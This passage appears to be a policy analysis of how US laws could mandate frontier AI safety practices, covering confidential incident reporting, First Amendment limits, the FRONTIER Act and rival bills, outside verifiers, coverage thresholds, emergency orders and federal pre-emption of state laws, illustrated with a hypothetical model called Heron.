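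Even if the law requires developers to test their models as well as disclose the results, a developer that fears a bad result can still test half-heartedly, for instance by giving the model poor tools. An outside evaluator could catch this, but lawyers may also advise staff to put fewer of their doubts in writing.

Aviation deals with part of the problem by keeping some reports confidential. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

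The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. NASA runs it because pilots didn't trust the regulator, which could punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing a report. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. People have sent in more than two million reports.

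A similar system could collect near misses in AI. Anonymity would be harder to preserve, because there are only a few leading developers and a detailed account of a model may reveal who made it. Aviation also has mandatory measures alongside confidential reporting. Manufacturers need official approval for a new aircraft, and airlines must report accidents.

### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A company can therefore challenge a law that makes it publish opinions about its own products.

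Courts are more willing to let the government compel speech when it requires only plain facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer's advertisement to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the cost to clients. It took a stricter view in 2018, siding with anti-abortion pregnancy centres that California had ordered to post notices, some about state-funded abortions.

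Two decisions by a federal appeals court in 2024 are closer to AI. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, challenged a California law that made large networks report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court found that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to take positions on controversial subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. The reports went to the state rather than the public, but the court still treated them as compelled speech.

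SB 53 requires developers to report facts, such as the date on which thieves took Heron's weights. It also requires a summary of how likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe, which involves judgement, and a developer could compare that summary to the reports in *NetChoice*. California could answer that whether a model helps someone make nerve gas is a technical question, with far less political content than the definition of hate speech. No court appears to have decided the matter.

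This objection is weaker against rules about conduct. Requiring Heron's developer to lock up its weights or check its customers' identities doesn't make it express an opinion. But if a law told the developer which answers its model must refuse, courts might treat that as a restriction on speech. Publishing weights may also count as speech, since some US courts have protected the publication of computer code.

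Companies that sue a state over an AI law may have federal support. CSIS says the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier models because it fears such regulation will discourage development. The Justice Department has already intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

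## How could a mandate be designed?

Most objections to a mandate apply to some designs more than others. For example, a pass mark written into law can be out of date within months, while a duty to report attacks stays useful much longer. Legislators have to decide who sets the standard, who checks compliance, which developers the law covers, and what happens to those that don't comply. In the United States, they also have to decide how a federal mandate would affect state laws.

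By December 2026 Congress had several proposals before it but had passed none. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It went to two committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In June the two sponsors had released a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

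In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. No text was public by mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters account of the bill's terms. The newest plan is the SAFE AI Act, which two House Democrats and a Republican outlined on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

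| Proposal | Main duties and powers | Stronger state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Frameworks, audits, licensed verifiers, incident reports, emergency orders | Blocked on three subjects | In House committees |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier rules with audits twice a year, among many other subjects | Blocked for three years if they regulate development | Discussion draft |
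| Senate bill | Duty of care; power to block a release | Overridden | Under negotiation |
| SAFE AI Act | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, fines, emergency powers | Allowed | Outline |

### Who sets the standard

In California, each company writes its own safety framework and the state holds the company to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep that arrangement but give a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. The official could probably require Heron's developer to state a numerical threshold for help with biological weapons, but it is less clear that the official could choose the number, because the bill refers to thresholds the developer itself uses. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the rule-making power "narrow".

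The largest developers would also need safeguards good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron brings benefits of $30 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so Heron passes this test. A filter costing $100 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an expected $2.5 billion in losses each year. The test doesn't seem to require the filter, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. An ordinary duty of reasonable care usually would, since the filter costs far less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The duty of care in the Senate talks might also require it, depending on its wording.

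Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a government-supervised industry body set standards. His model was FINRA, which writes rules for US brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Nearly all brokers that deal with the public have to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. A similar body could suit AI because most people who understand frontier models work for developers, and it could change a technical rule faster than Congress.

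But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm dominates it. An AI body might have fewer than ten members, each with a direct commercial interest in every rule. Expelling one of them could remove a large part of the market. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. An AI body would probably need similar review before it could expel a developer.

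In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), advocacy groups call government-set standards the minimum for any federal law. California may also adopt such standards, since recommendations the state released in November call for baseline standards set by the state, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. An agency has no commercial stake in selling models, but it has to recruit people who could earn more at a developer, and a new president or governor can change its priorities.

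### Broad principles or detailed rules

A law can require Heron's developer to take reasonable care against misuse, or to use filters that stop 95% of a fixed list of harmful requests. The broad principle covers tricks nobody has thought of yet, but the developer may learn only afterwards, from a regulator or a court, whether it did enough. The detailed rule is clear from the start but has the weaknesses of any fixed pass mark.

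The law professor Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that detailed rules take more work to write and broad standards take more work to apply. Detailed rules are therefore worth writing for situations that recur often in much the same form. They suit incident reporting, because every theft of model weights raises the same questions about whom to tell and how soon. A broad standard is better suited to decisions about releasing frontier models, which each company makes only a few times a year and which differ each time.

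A safe harbour can make a principle more predictable. The law keeps the broad duty but protects companies that follow an approved, detailed standard. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security framework, such as NIST's, a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. An early version of California's SB 813 would have helped developers defend themselves against injury claims if their model was certified.

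Legal protection for following a standard is harmful once the standard is outdated. Suppose Heron's filters meet an approved standard, but its staff discover that gangs are getting round them. If compliance gives complete protection, Heron has no legal reason to install a better filter. If compliance only creates a presumption that Heron took enough care, a hospital that sues can rebut that presumption by showing that Heron knew about the gap. Legislators could also make approval of a standard expire after a year, or let compliance protect a company from fines but not from lawsuits.

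Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through red-teaming, among other methods. This gives companies less reason to avoid testing for fear of what they might find.

### Who checks

Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its framework. The audit rules closely resemble those in Illinois. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", which would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. If Heron's developer promised to stop 80% of harmful requests, the auditor would check whether it had stopped that many, and the verifier would judge whether 80% was good enough.

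The verifier would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so that management couldn't soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it planned to do about any problems, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the plan. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

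Verifiers would propose their own tests when applying for a licence. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that this is better than government testing because "the tests don't exist yet". It also argues that the best independent work comes from small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that licences would bring money and talent into the field.

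The lack of tests is also a problem for the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary may license a verifier only after finding every part of its plan adequate. Without good tests, the official must either delay the first licence or approve a plan on weak evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which called for audits and comparable transparency reports that relied on methods nobody had developed. It concluded that such duties have to be introduced in sequence. The bill partly allows for this, because developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier until a year after the first verifier with spare capacity was licensed.

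Independence is harder to secure because the developer would choose and pay its verifier, and only a handful of companies would be large enough to need one. If five developers shared four verifiers, a verifier that lost one client could lose most of its income. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky securities paid for the ratings. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding. They would also lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless they had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

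The bill allows victims of a catastrophe to sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. It gives developers no such immunity. Few verifiers could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster without some protection of this kind, but their main reason to be careful is then the risk of losing their licence.

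The government could do the testing itself. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them, with fines starting at $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025 and has not moved further. Government testers know secrets about weapons that private firms don't, and they don't risk losing a client by failing a model. However, a government that wants its own country's AI companies to win might pressure its testers to pass a model.

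The main dispute in the Senate talks was also over who should run the tests. Stan reports that Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The draft Great American AI Act would have given the government's AI standards centre a permanent legal basis for such evaluations (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

### Which developers and harms the law covers

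California defines a large developer by computation and annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but adds spending on AI development. Over the previous three years, a large developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor quoted in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, says that tying coverage to investment spares start-ups.

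Whether a law sets its threshold by revenue or by AI spending changes who has to comply. A laboratory that spent $3 billion in three years on its first big model and earned $100 million would be exempt from California's main duties but subject to the FRONTIER Act's. A software company with revenue of $2 billion a year that spent $600 million on AI over the same period would be subject to California's main duties but not the FRONTIER Act's.

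None of these figures measures what a criminal could do with the model. They would also become less useful if better training methods produced a dangerous model with, say, 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass another act to cover that model.

A threshold based on tested capability would track danger more closely than one based on computation, as the classified cyber tests under the June 2026 executive order are meant to do. But someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it, and a developer that wants to avoid the law has a reason to test it poorly. Legislators could use computation to decide which developers must test, and the results to decide which of them face stricter duties. They would still need a way to bring a smaller model under the law if it proved dangerous, as the European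 Commission can.

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk by roughly the same scale of harm as the state laws, but it covers more misuse. Help with a cyber weapon counts even if people direct the attack, provided the help isn't publicly available. A gang's use of Heron to shut down hospitals across a country could therefore fall within the definition, but an attack on a single hospital probably wouldn't.

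Thresholds for frontier models are poorly suited to regulating sexual images. A model far below the frontier can undress people in photographs, and the harm from a single image would not reach a threshold of a billion dollars in damage. A law against this misuse would have to cover any service that offers image generation to the public, whatever the size of its model.

### What happens to a developer that fails

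The mildest consequence of violating a mandate is publicity. Fines are more severe, and the FRONTIER Act increases them by counting each day of a continuing violation separately. If Heron's developer filed an incident report 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million. A court could also order the developer to comply.

The bill sets fines for a developer that refuses to hire a verifier, give it access or respond to its report, but none specifically for ignoring the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary would have to specify in regulations when correction is compulsory.

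Liability is another option, and it doesn't require an official to act first. In October 2026 a House Democrat published draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law wouldn't solve the problem of identifying which model a gang used.

The FRONTIER Act's strongest power is an emergency order, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose the Secretary suspended a model on 1 March without warning. Its developer would have ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide, and would bear the burden of justifying the order. The first order would lapse by 15 April. To keep the model suspended after that, the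 Secretary would need a final order with written reasons. That order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

A judge could review the final order but could not review the first one separately, except on constitutional claims. If Heron earned $10 million a day, a mistaken suspension could cost its developer $450 million before any court considered the evidence. A company that disobeyed would risk a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

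The order would also cover retrained versions of Heron and, normally, later models trained largely on Heron's answers. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them, so it wouldn't stop a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", which gives the Secretary little guidance. The Bureau of AI criticises emergency powers of this kind for leaving the trigger undefined and the shutdown procedure untested. The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of such a risk. This protects developers from improvised bans, but it could also prevent the government from using other powers, such as export controls, when its main reason is an imminent catastrophe.

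Other proposals would intervene earlier. The Senate bill would let the government block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan would let the government block risky training. It also calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

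Blocking training would keep thieves from stealing a dangerous model, because the model wouldn't exist. But officials would have to predict the model's abilities instead of testing them, so they would probably make more mistakes. The waiting period is mainly meant to slow the use of AI to improve AI. It has less to do with misuse, though a developer could use the time to strengthen its filters.

### Why pre-emption divides supporters of regulation

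Pre-emption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. The June draft would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on use and deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

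Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but also "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws.

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws, but permanently. States could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, having outsiders audit them, or reporting incidents. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although a state might argue that the duties it already imposes aren't "new". States could still protect minors, regulate how people use models and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could also request the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal law.

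The bill does not delay pre-emption, but it would give developers a year to publish a federal framework. California's duty to publish and follow a framework could therefore lapse as much as a year before the federal duty began.

Smaller models could fall into a second gap, because the ban on state rules applies to developers of any AI model, while the federal duties start at 10²⁶ operations. If a developer trained a dangerous model with half that much computation, federal law wouldn't require it to report a catastrophe, and states would be barred from doing so. However, the three blocked subjects don't expressly include safeguards themselves. Courts would probably have to decide, but California might still be able to require filters of a certain quality, though not an outside check that they worked.

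Obernolte and Trahan argued for one set of rules in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer can't easily sell a different version of Heron in each state, so the strictest state can set policy for the whole country. This is a small burden on developers at present because the three state laws are so similar. The burden would grow if California and New York wrote different technical standards.

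Supporters of a federal floor that states may exceed worry more about weak federal rules or a regulator that doesn't enforce them. The states acted on frontier models while Congress was still debating, and Illinois required audits before any federal law did. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants to leave room for Utah's own safeguards, so the disagreement doesn't simply follow party lines.

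One possible compromise is for federal law to override a state duty only once an equally strict federal duty is in force. Illinois already uses a condition of this kind for federal audits. Developers would eventually have a single set of duties, without a period in which they had none.

### Which practices suit a mandate

A legal duty works best when outsiders can see whether a company complies, a usable standard exists, and mistakes do little harm. It is most needed when a voluntary practice would fail because some companies would not adopt it. The table applies these tests to six practices, and the ratings are judgements based on the evidence so far.

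| Practice | Can outsiders see compliance? | Is there a usable standard? | What does an error cost? | Does it fail if some abstain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Partly | Yes, but existing US definitions are narrow | Little | Partly |
| Disclosure | Publication yes, accuracy no | For topics, but not for comparable results | Usually little | Mostly no |
| Board committee | Existence yes, influence no | Partly | Moderate | No |
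| Outside audit | Yes, but quality is harder to judge | For following a framework, but not for its adequacy | Moderate | Partly |
| Delay | Release date yes, reasons no | No | High in both directions | Yes, if a rival is close |
| Rollback | Yes, through drills | No, but one would be easy to write | Moderate, usually reversible | Partly |

**Incident reports** are the easiest practice to require. An unnecessary report wastes some staff time, but a missing one can let a gang attack another hospital. A developer can hide an incident that only it has noticed, but a daily fine makes this risky because victims, employees or other developers may reveal the incident later. Each report is useful even if some companies don't file any. The definition of an incident needs the most work. The FRONTIER Act would improve on the state laws by requiring a report whenever someone stole a model's weights, even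 if nobody had been hurt yet. It would still leave out an espionage campaign like the one Anthropic found in 2025, because the damage was too small.

**Disclosure** is also cheap. Anyone can check whether a company has published a report, but only an auditor or an insider can check whether it is true. Without common tests, Heron's developer and its rival can both report that their filters stop 90% of attacks and mean very different things. A law could set the topics that reports must cover now and add common measurements as they become reliable.

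The case for a compulsory **board committee** is weaker. An official can confirm that Heron's developer has a committee of four independent directors, but can't easily tell whether they ever challenge management. A company's committee also works just as well if its rivals don't have one. The law could instead require companies to make a named executive responsible for misuse risk and to let auditors and safety staff report directly to the board. Each company could then choose its own structure.

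Compulsory **outside audits** could begin with compliance, because auditors already know how to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept records and restricted access to its model weights. They have no agreed way to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and a wrong judgment could hold back a useful model or reassure people about a dangerous one. Opinions on adequacy could therefore start as advice to the regulator and gain legal force once different auditors reached similar conclusions about the same model.

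No US state law specifically requires developers to be able to roll back a model, though this would be fairly simple to regulate. A rule could require every developer that offers a frontier model as a service to keep a safer version ready, restore it within 24 hours, and prove twice a year that it can. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025. A mistaken rollback disrupts customers, but the developer can usually reverse it. The rule wouldn't work for models with published weights, so their developers would need stricter tests before release.

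**Delay** is the hardest practice to put into law, and the one that voluntary promises support least. A company that waits alone can lose ground to its rivals, which is a reason for a common rule. But there is no agreed measure of when a model is safe enough, and an error in either direction can do serious harm. A short, fixed wait avoids part of this problem, because anyone could check the dates and officials wouldn't have to certify that a model was safe. The law could require developers to give government testers their most capable models 30 days before release, which would make the voluntary process of June 2026 mandatory. If officials found an imminent danger during those 30 days, they could use an emergency power to extend the wait.

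Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would be harder to enforce because it concerns a company's internal use of a model. The public can see when Heron goes on sale, but only someone inside the company can tell whether it is already helping to build Heron 2.
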